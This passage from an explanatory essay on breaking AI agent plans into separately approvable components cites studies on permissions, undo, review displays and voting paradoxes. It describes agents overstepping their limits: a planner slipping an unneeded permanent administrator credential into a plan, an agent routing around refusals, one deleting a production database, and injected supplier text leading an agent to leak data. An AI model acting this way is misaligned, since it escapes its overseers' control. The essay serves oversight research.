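No cut can have a capacity below 4, because four units of water can flow through the pipes from the source to D and on to C. From there, one unit goes straight to the sink through C's own pipe, one goes through A and two go through B. Any cut has to stop all four units. The approver can check this by hand, without trusting the program that found the answer.

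If the planner makes F a prerequisite of C, another five units can flow through F. The minimum cut is then 9 and the best value is 3. If she valued F at −9, the losses would total 13, more than all the gains, and the minimum cut would mean rejecting everything.

She can also use the method to see how much each dependency lowers the plan's value to her. With the F line in the plan, her best value is 3. If she reruns the calculation with one dependency removed, the best value rises to 4 without C's need for A, 5 without C's need for B, 8 without C's need for F, and 12 without D's need for C. But D does need C, because customers can't use a server with no data on it. So she can use the numbers to find where a good answer from the planner would be worth the most, but not to identify false dependencies. She needs the written reasons to know whether to ask.

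Picard and Queyranne add two simplifications that would also help a human reader. One merges components that depend on each other in a circle. The other turns the graph into a two-column list, with each gain beside all the losses it requires, directly or indirectly. For the move, the gains from D and E each require A, B and C. With the false dependency in the plan, F would also appear beside both gains, and she could find it without tracing any arrows.

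The method only handles "needs all of". For "needs one of", she can run it once for each alternative. If she gives a temporary credential a value of −1, the cut with that credential is 5 and the value is 7, compared with 3 for F. That works for one choice, but 20 either-or choices give about a million combinations. Finding the cheapest collection of tools that covers a list of requirements, when several tools can meet each one, is the set cover problem, which has no known method that is fast in every case. The method also can't represent the disk that has room for the backup or the upgrade but not both.

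A more basic difficulty is that real approvers don't have a number for each step. They might manage rough estimates, which are enough here. Steps A to E remain the best choice as long as F and G have negative value, E has positive value, and D adds more value than A, B and C together take away.

### Running the parts

Everything so far relies on the planner getting the dependencies right. For code, software can check them directly by copying the project, applying some of the changes and seeing whether the copy still runs.

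*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes RucTangle, a system that splits the large code changes, or patches, that coding agents write. A patch often mixes several purposes, such as a new feature and a cleanup of old code. RucTangle divides it into a sequence of commits, which are saved changes with a short message explaining each. The project has to run after every commit, as the Linux kernel's guidelines also require for a series of patches.

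Their example shows why this is hard. A patch changes how much a program writes to its log and also switches its storage from "local" to "sqlite". The storage switch takes two edits. The first replaces the "local" entry in a dictionary of available backends with "sqlite", and the second changes the name of the default backend. When the program starts, it looks up the default in the dictionary. With only the first edit, it looks for a "local" entry that has been removed. With only the second, it looks for a "sqlite" entry that hasn't been added. Either way it crashes, so the two edits must go into one commit. The logging change can go into a separate one.

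RucTangle starts by having an agent read the patch and the project, group the changes by purpose and put the groups in order. It checks that every change belongs to exactly one commit, then applies the commits one at a time and tests whether the project still runs. If it doesn't, RucTangle first tries a different order, because one commit may use a file that a later one creates. If that fails, an agent gets the error message and regroups the changes, up to two times. If the project still doesn't run after one of the commits, RucTangle merges that commit with the next one, and keeps merging until the project runs. The final code is always the same as in the original patch.

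Jiang and colleagues tried this on 131 patches that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 100 Python projects. The typical patch touched seven files and added 350 lines.

| Method | Average number of commits | Histories that run after every commit |
|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.2 | 72.5% |
| One commit per block of changed lines | 29.7 | 62.6% |
| Armchr | 6.5 | 79.4% |
| Atomizer | 7.5 | 73.8% |
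| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% |

Armchr and Atomizer are earlier tools that also use language models to group changes. The 100% result is less impressive than it looks, because RucTangle can always merge the parts back into a single commit, which runs if the finished patch does. The better evidence is that it left only one patch whole and split the typical one into eight commits.

"Runs" is also a weak check here, since it means only that the project's tests can load. When Jiang and colleagues also ran the tests, on average 1.7% of those that passed at the end had broken somewhere along RucTangle's sequence, compared with 16% to 32% for the other methods.

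RucTangle makes it safe to stop after any commit in one particular order, but not to accept any combination of commits. Eight commits have nine stopping points, counting the start, but 256 possible combinations. A reviewer who rejects only the third commit has no assurance that the other seven will run. Jiang and colleagues mention a benchmark that comes closer to testing this, called AtomicCommitBench. It takes the finished code, reverses one commit at a time and reruns selected tests, so it covers only the rejection of a single commit.

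Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the split history helps with later repairs. They collected 453 agent-written patches that had broken previously passing tests, and asked other models to fix them with or without the history. A repair counted as successful if it fixed the broken tests and broke nothing else. With RucTangle's history, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. Of four more models that each tried 150 of the patches, two improved, one stayed the same and one fell from 75 successes to 73. Five of the six models also broke working tests more often with the history than without it.

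The models given RucTangle's history also got a hint about which commit had probably caused the fault. RucTangle can provide this hint because every version runs. Jiang and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the smaller commits, but when they merged commits at random until half were left, one model's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%. That suggests smaller parts help a little, though merging also made the hint less precise.

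A wrong reason in a component record can be worse than no reason, even when test results contradict it. In one of the failures, an agent had deleted code that added line breaks to a program's help text, which broke eight tests. RucTangle found the right commit, but it had generated a message for that commit describing the line breaks as redundant. A repair model proposed restoring the code several times, went back to the message each time, and ran out of steps without changing anything. On another attempt, the same model's reasoning included the same doubts, but it restored the code and fixed all eight tests.

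### Undoing steps that have already run

Most of what an agent does outside a code project can't be tried on a copy first. The approver may also change her mind halfway, or a step may fail after others have finished. For these cases, the last entry in the record is how to undo a component.

The usual approach comes from databases. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, for jobs that run so long that locking the data until the end would hold up everyone else. A saga splits the job into smaller steps, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. For each step, the programmer also writes a compensating step that reverses it. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps for everything already done, starting with the most recent.

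Suppose the approver stops the database move after C. The agent deletes the copied data, cancels the new server and, if the approver wants, deletes the backup. The order matters because the components still in force must always form an approvable set. If the agent cancelled the server while customers were using it, D would be in force without B.

Compensating for a step may not reverse all its effects. Cancelling the server doesn't refund the first month's rent. If the agent sends customers back to the old server a day after D, it first has to copy over that day's orders, which exist only on the new server. Deleting the credential stops the agent from using it again but doesn't reverse what the agent has already done with it.

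Some steps also make it impossible to undo others. Sending customers back requires the old server, which E deletes. The planner should record this because it gives the approver a reason to approve A to D now and leave E for a week. She pays a little extra rent but can still send customers back during that time.

Another approach is to contain each subtask's effects until someone accepts them. Koh and colleagues' system runs each subtask on its own virtual machine, and the manager chooses which new or changed files to keep. If the manager drops a subtask's files, the user has nothing to clean up on their own machine. This works for drafting documents or searching for hotels, but not for renting a server, switching traffic or granting a credential, since those take effect outside the virtual machine.

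The need to undo the move could also be an argument for F, since the agent can't undo it without access to both servers. But if the approver keeps the old server for a week, access that expires at the end of that week is enough.

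## Where should a plan be cut, and into how many parts?

An approver can use component records only if she can sensibly accept or refuse each component. She can't do that when she gets forty prompts about copying the data or a single decision on the whole move, so the planner has to cut the plan somewhere in between.

### Strong ties inside, weak ties between

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch as a single piece, which falls apart if he is interrupted before finishing it. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only the assembly he is working on when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes about one attempt in 23,000, while Hora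 finishes about nine assemblies in ten.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak ones between groups. One of his examples is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. Heat evens out quickly inside a room, so over an hour one can study each room on its own. Over several days, heat also passes through the thick walls. Weak ties between the parts of a plan can add up in the same way, so parts that look harmless individually can do harm together.

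The database move has four dependencies: C depends on A and B, D depends on C, and E depends on D. If the planner puts A to D in one component, only E's dependency on D crosses a boundary. But counting the dependencies that cross boundaries isn't enough to decide where to cut. The count would be lowest with all seven steps in one component, and it treats E's dependency on D the same as D's dependency on C.

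In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas argued against dividing a program by the order of its steps. He compared two designs for a small indexing program. In the first, each module handled one stage of the processing. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores its lines of text. Changing how the lines were stored meant changing every module in the first design but only one in the second.

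A planner that writes one component for each step divides the plan by the order of events. Suppose C, D and E all log in with the credential from F. An approver who refuses F then has to get C, D and E rewritten too. If C, D and E each need "access to both servers until the move is finished" instead, and one line of the plan settles how the agent gets that access, she can replace the permanent credential with a temporary one without changing the rest. Parnas wanted modules to hide their decisions because other programmers didn't need to know them, but an approver does, so the component record has to show her the choice even if no other component relies on it.

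### The database move in four components

A component should have a purpose that the approver can judge. She has an opinion on whether customers should use the new server, but probably none on copying tables, which she wants only because the move requires it. A, B and C each have a negative value on its own, so if she is asked about them separately, she may refuse steps she needs. The planner should put such a step in the same component as the step it serves. A step that serves two purposes should stay separate. For instance, if the auditors also want a copy of the database, A needs its own component, because otherwise refusing the move would also deny them the copy.

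The work may stop at any boundary between components, since she can accept everything before it and nothing after it. Stopping after D is safe because customers are on the new server and the company still has the old one. Stopping after C is useless, and harmful if the agent has frozen the old database.

The planner should also cut before any step that the agent can't undo. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. In the move, the step that can't be undone is E, and the approver can leave it for a week only if it is a separate component.

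These rules give four components.

| Component | Steps | What the approver decides | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move customers to the new server | A to D | Whether customers should use the new server | +6 |
| Delete the old server | E | Whether to give up the way back | +2 |
| Permanent administrator credential | F | Whether the agent keeps its rights after the job | −5 |
| Upgrade the reporting tool | G | Whether she wants the upgrade now | −1 |

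She now makes four decisions instead of seven. She can approve nothing, the move, or the move and the deletion, and add F, G, both or neither, which makes 12 approvable sets instead of 28. The 16 sets she can no longer approve all had negative values, such as a backup with an empty server. All seven sets that were worth more than doing nothing are still available.

The result depends on the planner grouping the right steps together. If it put the credential in the first component, that component would still be worth 1 to her, or 3 with the deletion, and she would accept it. If it put the credential in with the deletion, the pair would be worth −3, and she would refuse both and still accept the move. A planner can hide more in a component that the approver badly wants, so she should read the large first component most carefully.

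### Money, access and permissions

F is a separate component because no other step needs it and it outlasts the job. B is harder to classify because renting a server costs money, which makes it a resource item too, but the approver can't refuse the rental and still approve the move.

The planner should still list the rent on its own line inside the first component, with the amount and end date. She can usually approve a smaller amount of a resource, which is rarely possible with a step. She can't sensibly approve half a copy, but she can approve a smaller server, or 20 hours of access instead of permanent access. If the rent appears only as part of "move customers to the new server", she has no figure to question.

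The end date matters because permissions tend to grow. Wang and colleagues found that users of most agent products can easily widen an agent's permissions, by clicking "always allow" or approving for a whole session, but only two of the systems they examined let users narrow them again. They also cite a Replit agent that deleted a production database in July 2025, and attribute the loss to a configuration that gave it write access to live systems during a development task.

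Broad access can also let an agent do more than the user asked without breaking any rule. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' permission requests. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. Someone who approves a step that includes "access to the workspace" is also allowing changes to other projects, probably without thinking about it.

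The survey also suggests that people check a request more carefully when they can see that it is sensitive. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent the highest level of access to a machine. Many of them would probably refuse F if it had its own line, but might not notice it inside "copy the data".

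But asking about a part separately doesn't guarantee that the person will refuse it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested something close to separate listing on 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some were asked to approve each action, some left the decisions to a second model, and some wrote rules in advance. For the last group, a language model sorted the agent's actions by their consequences into plain-language categories, and each person set every category to "allow", "ask" or "never".

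The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the run, and they approved much of what they were shown. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond what the user had requested, and a person had just approved 133 of them. This group had the highest approval rate of the three groups for all seven kinds of overreach in the test. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the test was a simulation, so nobody's own money or email was at risk. Still, the result suggests that although listing F separately lets an approver refuse it, she may approve it even when it is clearly labeled.

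### When there are too many decisions

In most agent products, users approve units much smaller than subgoals. Wang and colleagues sorted approval in current products, as of April 2026, by the unit the user approves.

| Unit of approval | Products that use it | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Claude Code, Manus, Cursor, Windsurf | About forty prompts for C alone |
| Call to an outside tool | ChatGPT's actions, LangChain | One prompt each time the agent calls the hosting service |
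| Whole plan | Devin, which also asks again about the finished code | One decision on all seven steps |
| Session | Copilot's command-line tool | One decision at the start |
| Crossing a set boundary | Codex, approximately | A prompt only when the agent leaves its protected area |

None of these units is a subgoal, although the tools from fal and Obvious, which let users remove or block single steps, come close. Wang and colleagues also found that users get the least information for the decisions they make most often. A typical prompt shows one line of raw command text, while readable plans and side-by-side comparisons of changes appear with rarer decisions.

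The most common way to reduce the number of prompts is to remember the user's earlier approvals. Wang and colleagues describe a better method, used in a research system called RTBAS, which estimates the risk of each action and prompts the user only for risky ones. RTBAS stopped every targeted attack in its tests and lost only 2% of its usefulness, but none of the 21 products used this method. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the products.

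Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, which date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products, give some idea of what happens when people tire of answering prompts. The researchers judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. The researchers attributed this to fatigue, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the user saw a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

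These were all reports of something going wrong. They leave out sessions in which automatic approval did no harm and sessions in which a careful reader stopped a bad command, so we can't use them to work out how much automatic approval raises the risk. They do show that a small unit can still be unclear. "python3 setup.py" is a very small request, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

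In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, users reported the same fatigue. About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were judging their own carefulness, so the true figures are probably worse. They were also volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media. Of the respondents, 56% wanted finer control over permissions, even though many already skim the prompts they get or approve them by default.

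One explanation for both answers is that people want to set finer limits without answering more questions. A survey respondent, for example, asked to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to watch them all the time. An approver who decides on four components before the run sets limits of this kind.

Small units also make it less clear how much a refusal rules out. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the approver of the move refuses the command that creates an administrator account, the agent might add its existing account to the administrators' group instead. If she refuses the component "permanent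 administrator rights", she rules out both.

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to make most actions reversible and ask about the result. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and asks during the run only about actions that can't be undone, such as reading a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without it, and users had fewer interruptions with it. On 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the change was still waiting for the user's decision.

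That approach implements the rule about irreversible steps in software. It works well for files, but it can't hold back a server rental or a switch of customer traffic. It also leaves the user with one large batch to commit, abort or postpone at the end, so an unwanted change among a hundred wanted ones is easy to miss and awkward to refuse.

### How often to stop a running agent

When work must happen in sequence, the best number of parts depends partly on how long the whole task will take. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and filling in a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end, because one early mistake could ruin everything after it. Most handled a mistake by confirming that something was wrong, searching the history for where it happened, correcting it, and having the agent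 redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues built a model of this pattern that places checks to minimise the total expected time.

To see the trade-off in a simplified case, suppose a job has 30 one-minute steps, each with a 2% chance of going wrong. A check takes one minute and catches any mistake. If it finds one, the agent redoes everything since the last check.

| Steps between checks | Checks if nothing goes wrong | Expected time in minutes |
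|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 61 |
| 3 | 10 | 42 |
| 6 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 30 | 1 | 57 |

Checking every step takes even longer than checking once at the end. Between those extremes, the number of checks hardly matters, since three do as well as five. The planner can therefore put the checks where they make sense to the approver and lose almost no time. In Simon's parable of the watchmakers, a phone call makes the watchmaker who builds in subassemblies lose only the one he is working on. Similarly, an agent's mistake spoils only the work done since the last check.

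In this model, the best gap between checks grows roughly with the square root of the cost of a check divided by the error rate. If the agent made a tenth as many mistakes, the best gap would grow from about 6 steps to about 22. Zhou and colleagues assumed quite unreliable agents, citing success rates of about 30% on multi-step tasks, and agents have improved since. A more reliable agent justifies fewer checks during the copy, but it doesn't justify combining F with the move, because the planner included F on purpose and a lower error rate won't remove it.

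Zhou and colleagues then tested their own model on 48 people, who each supervised agents with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end, and repaired the agents' mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. This is the best evidence that dividing an agent's work can help the person supervising it. But the study measured time and preference on tasks with mistakes to repair, not whether people notice a request they would rather refuse.

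### Does splitting help reviewers find problems?

The closest experiments come from code review, where one programmer reads another's changes before they go into the project. *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (Yida Tao and Sunghun Kim, 2015) examined 453 changes to open-source projects and found that up to 29% mixed several purposes. Tao and Kim built a tool that splits such a change into parts with one purpose each, and called its early results promising. People, not AI, wrote all of this code, and the paper is more useful as a way of splitting changes than as proof that reviewers do better afterwards.

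Marco di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested that in *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review*, a controlled experiment with 28 developers, some professionals and some graduate students. Some reviewed a large mixed change, and others reviewed the same work divided into coherent parts, again written by people. Those with the divided version reported fewer problems that weren't real and looked around the surrounding code more. But they did not find more of the real defects or better understand the reasons for the change.

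With only 28 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in finding defects. The drop in false alarms would still help the person approving the move, because it would mean fewer pointless redrafts. The earlier test, in which RucTangle's split histories helped other language models repair code a little, had no human reviewers.

The nearest evidence on work done by AI comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long log of steps with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In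 six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of shortening the log: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to evidence, and a specification. The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification.

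That ranking favours dividing the work by what it must achieve over dividing it by steps, as the rule about subgoals does, but the support is weak. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference, and people took over two minutes longer with the specification than with either of the others. Their explanations are perhaps more informative. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. An approver reading A to G in order could make the same mistake, because when seven steps look sensible and come in a sensible order, a credential in the sixth looks like part of the job.

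The third study, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, was the most careful. They built a new display around the specification, linked each requirement to the evidence in the log, and had every participant do four tasks with each display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The table gives each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

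| Measure | Ordinary log | New display | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

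The difference in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. With 12 participants the intervals are very wide, and only the last one excludes zero, just barely. That result is also the worrying one, because people who accepted a wrong answer were surer of it with the better display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green check marks, which came from the agent's own account of what it had done, raised people's confidence. A plan in four tidy components could reassure an approver in the same way, particularly if the planner also wrote the components' purposes.

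Participants in the first study could edit the agent's plan before it ran and refuse its consequential actions, but the researchers measured whether the finished task was correct, not whether people caught something unwanted in the plan. In the second and third studies, people checked finished answers using highlights and summaries that the researchers had prepared by hand, perhaps more carefully than a planner would.

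### Choosing a size

None of these experiments shows that people find more problems in divided work. That weakens one argument for partial approval but not the main one. Someone who approves an undivided plan accepts F even if she notices it, whereas she can reject F if it is a separate part. Splitting would therefore be useful even if it didn't help her find more problems, as long as she sometimes notices F.

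Based on the studies, the planner should keep different purposes apart and leave single commands out of the approval. Asking separately about irreversible steps and permissions is supported more by reasoning than by experiments, though it fits what practitioners say they look at. The database move splits into the four components above because it has one main purpose, one irreversible step and two extras, and a different job would need a different number.

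Nobody has found how many components approvers will read before they stop. The seven-line limit in the Excel tool described earlier was a design choice, and the tool's experiment compared planning with no planning, not different line limits. A job with hundreds of steps would probably need nested components, so that the approver sees a few and opens the ones she doubts. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies asked for this kind of overview with the detail underneath, but the display that offered it didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

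Most of the people in these studies were programmers or worked at technology firms. Yan's participants had no professional software background, and they approved a lot they hadn't asked for. The studies also had no planner that tried to get something approved without the reader noticing. A direct test would show different people the same plan, which includes an unneeded credential, either whole, in four components, in seven, or command by command, and count how many refuse the credential but still approve the move.

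## What can go wrong when parts are approved one at a time?

An approver can notice everything in a plan, judge each part correctly, and still get a bad result because she judged the parts separately. In the database move, the backup (A), the new server (B) and the data copy (C) all have negative values. If she asks only whether each step is worth having, she rejects those three and accepts the switch of customer traffic (D) and the deletion of the old server (E).

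Neither D nor E can run without the copy. If the software removes them too, her plan is empty and she loses a move worth 8. If it leaves them in, the agent takes the service down.

### When the worth of one part depends on another

A person's preferences are separable if what she wants on one question doesn't depend on how the other questions turn out. The approver's view of G is separable, since she doesn't want the upgrade now whatever happens to the rest of the plan. Her view of C is not separable, because copying the data wastes money if customers stay on the old server but is necessary if they move. C's separate value of −1 is correct, but she can't decide whether to approve C from that value alone.

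Economists and political scientists mostly study this problem in votes on several proposals at once. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, distinguish complements, which are worth more together than separately, from substitutes, which are worth less together. Steps A to D are complements. A larger disk and a clean-up of old files might be substitutes, because either one makes enough room for the backup. Cost can also link otherwise unrelated proposals. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, show that voters who care about the total cost have non-separable preferences. Such a voter might approve any one of three upgrades but not all three.

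For complements, a single approver can avoid the problem if the planner asks her about the goal before the steps. Once she has said that she wants customers on the new server, she no longer has to decide on A, B and C separately. Putting A to D in one component has the same effect. With substitutes, she wants only one of the two, and a single component would give her both or neither, so the planner has to present them as a choice.

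### Several approvers and a result nobody chose

Suppose three people share the decision, and the planner offers three optional extras for the night of the move. Each extra takes two hours and the company can keep its site offline for four, so any two fit. All three extras would keep the site down into the working day, and every member likes that outcome least, even less than having no extras. Each member votes for a pair.

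| Member | Second backup | Larger disk | Reporting upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | yes | yes | no |
| Finance | yes | no | yes |
| Security | no | yes | yes |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 |

The committee has approved all three extras, which is the worst outcome for every member. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that majority votes taken item by item can pick a set that everyone likes less than every other set. This can happen when some voters have non-separable preferences, meaning that what they want on one item depends on what is decided on others.

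The votes in the table are an example of the paradox described in *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998). When people vote on three proposals, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest of them voted for. In an example with 13 voters, nobody votes for the winning combination, although each of the other seven gets at least one vote. With only two proposals, the winning combination can do no worse than third out of four, but it can still be unpopular. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both a budget and the NAFTA trade agreement, but according to Brams and colleagues, only 18% of members voted for both.

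They also checked about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when voters faced 28 state propositions. No ballot matched the county's result on all 28, which isn't surprising because there are about 268 million ways to answer yes or no 28 times. Three of the propositions, all environmental bonds, make a better test. The county's voters passed two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of them had chosen. About a quarter had voted for all three and another quarter against all three.

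The paradox is only about how votes add up, so it doesn't prove that anyone is worse off. If the three extras were unrelated, each committee member would get two they wanted and one they didn't, which is an ordinary compromise. The harm in the table comes from the four-hour limit.

The paradox needs several voters, because a single approver always gets exactly the combination she voted for. Non-separable preferences can cause trouble for one approver or for many. If every committee member who votes for a step also votes for whatever it needs, a majority vote won't approve a step without its prerequisites, such as the copy without the server. But the approved steps can still break a limit like the four hours, even if each member's choices respected it.

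The committee could vote on one extra at a time and announce each result before the next vote. After two extras had passed, everyone would know the night was full and would reject the third. Lacy and Niou find that voting in sequence prevents voters from choosing a set that everyone likes less than every other set. But *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* describes cases in which rational voters who know each other's preferences still choose an outcome that all of them rank near the bottom. Changing the order of the votes doesn't completely prevent this.

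### Two sensible choices that make a bad pair

In the examples so far, the approver has to know something about the world, such as what a copy is for. Psychologists have found that people also fail to combine decisions when they only have to add two numbers. Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked 150 students to make two choices and told them to look at both before answering. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance to gain $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

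Most people took the sure gain (84%) and the risky loss (87%). Each choice is reasonable for someone who prefers a certain gain and would gamble to avoid a loss, but the two seem less reasonable together once their outcomes are added up.

| Pair | Chosen by | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | 73% | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | 3% | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

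The chances are the same in both rows, and the less popular pair pays $10 more in either case. Economists call the popular pair dominated, because nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to take it. When Tversky and Kahneman gave another 86 people the two pairs with the amounts already added up, all of them chose the better one.

Deciding each question without regard to the others is called narrow bracketing. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the experiment in a London laboratory with amounts a hundred times smaller, in pounds. Fewer participants chose the dominated pair there, 28% when the gains and losses were real and 34% when they were hypothetical. With the large amounts, also hypothetical, 54% chose it in the laboratory and 66% in a survey of the general US population. When the researchers listed the combined outcomes, the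 share choosing it fell to zero in the laboratory and 6% in the survey.

For a different pair of gambles in the survey, 29% of people chose the dominated pair even when shown the combined outcomes, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. They also prove that anyone who decides separately will choose a dominated pair for some set of gambles, unless their attitude to risk is the same at every level of gain and loss.

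Later work suggests that the habit is widespread. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) had people divide several budgets that they could have treated as one. A preliminary version of the paper ruled out fully combined decisions for 85% to 100% of the subjects in its three experiments.

These percentages don't carry over to plans, because most people who run a database know what a backup is for, while nothing in a pair of gambles hints at how they are related. But the people in the first experiment had both decisions on the same page and were told to read both, and most still treated them separately. So an approver who can see all seven steps on one screen may not add up their effects either. The planner or its software should show her the total for each combination she is likely to consider.

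### Parts that are harmless until they meet

Adding up the values of components doesn't account for harm that occurs only when they are combined. Suppose the plan for the database move has one more optional component, which deletes the backup a week after the move to save storage. The approver values that at +1 and E, the deletion of the old server, at +2. If the copy turns out to have lost some records, the company can restore them from the old server or the backup, so deleting only one of these is safe. The values for deleting both add up to +3, but the company would then have no way to recover the lost records.

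The planner would have to state the limit separately: "keep either the old server or the backup until someone has checked the copy." The same was true of the disk that had room for only one of two steps. The two requests might also reach different people in different weeks, and each person could reasonably assume the other copy still existed.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that ask for approval one action at a time. In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Misleading text in a supplier's note causes the agent to put the detailed invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has allowed that tool and that recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so the only thing wrong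 is where the file's contents came from.

Hossain and colleagues propose an approval screen they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. At the top is the user's original restriction, quoted word for word. Below that is the exact action, taken from a log of what the agent did, not from the agent's own description. One sentence then states the combined effect. In the example, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from detailed invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Each part of the sentence links to the logged events behind it, and missing evidence is marked as missing. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the rule.

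The study tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers in four groups of 20, and each group used a different screen. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and in half of them the request broke the user's restriction.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
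| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Details, the restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The proposed ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. The ledger and the full log contain the same facts, so comparing them measures the effect of the arrangement. After adjustment, the ledger did better by 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, which is encouraging but could be chance. Where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short for such chains.

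They also tested whether software can find the combined effects without human reviewers. Their monitor tracks which files came from which others, and it caught 107 of 120 violations. When it was allowed to block actions, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also finished four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks.

The monitor compares each action with a restriction the user has written down. With that comparison, it caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without it, the monitor caught only 30 and raised more false alarms. The approver of the database move would have to write down that one old copy must survive. A planner could use the component records to write the sentence about combined effects ("after these steps, no copy from before the move will exist"), but the approver is much more likely to get that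 sentence if she has asked for it.

### Splitting a project to make its effects look small

Separate approval was a problem for governments long before software agents. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In what lawyers call segmentation, an agency could divide a long highway into short segments, find that each has minor effects, and never study the whole road.

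A common test for improper splitting is whether a segment has "independent utility", meaning it would be usable and worth the money even if nobody built the rest. A road that ends in a field fails this test, so the agency has to study it together with the next stretch.

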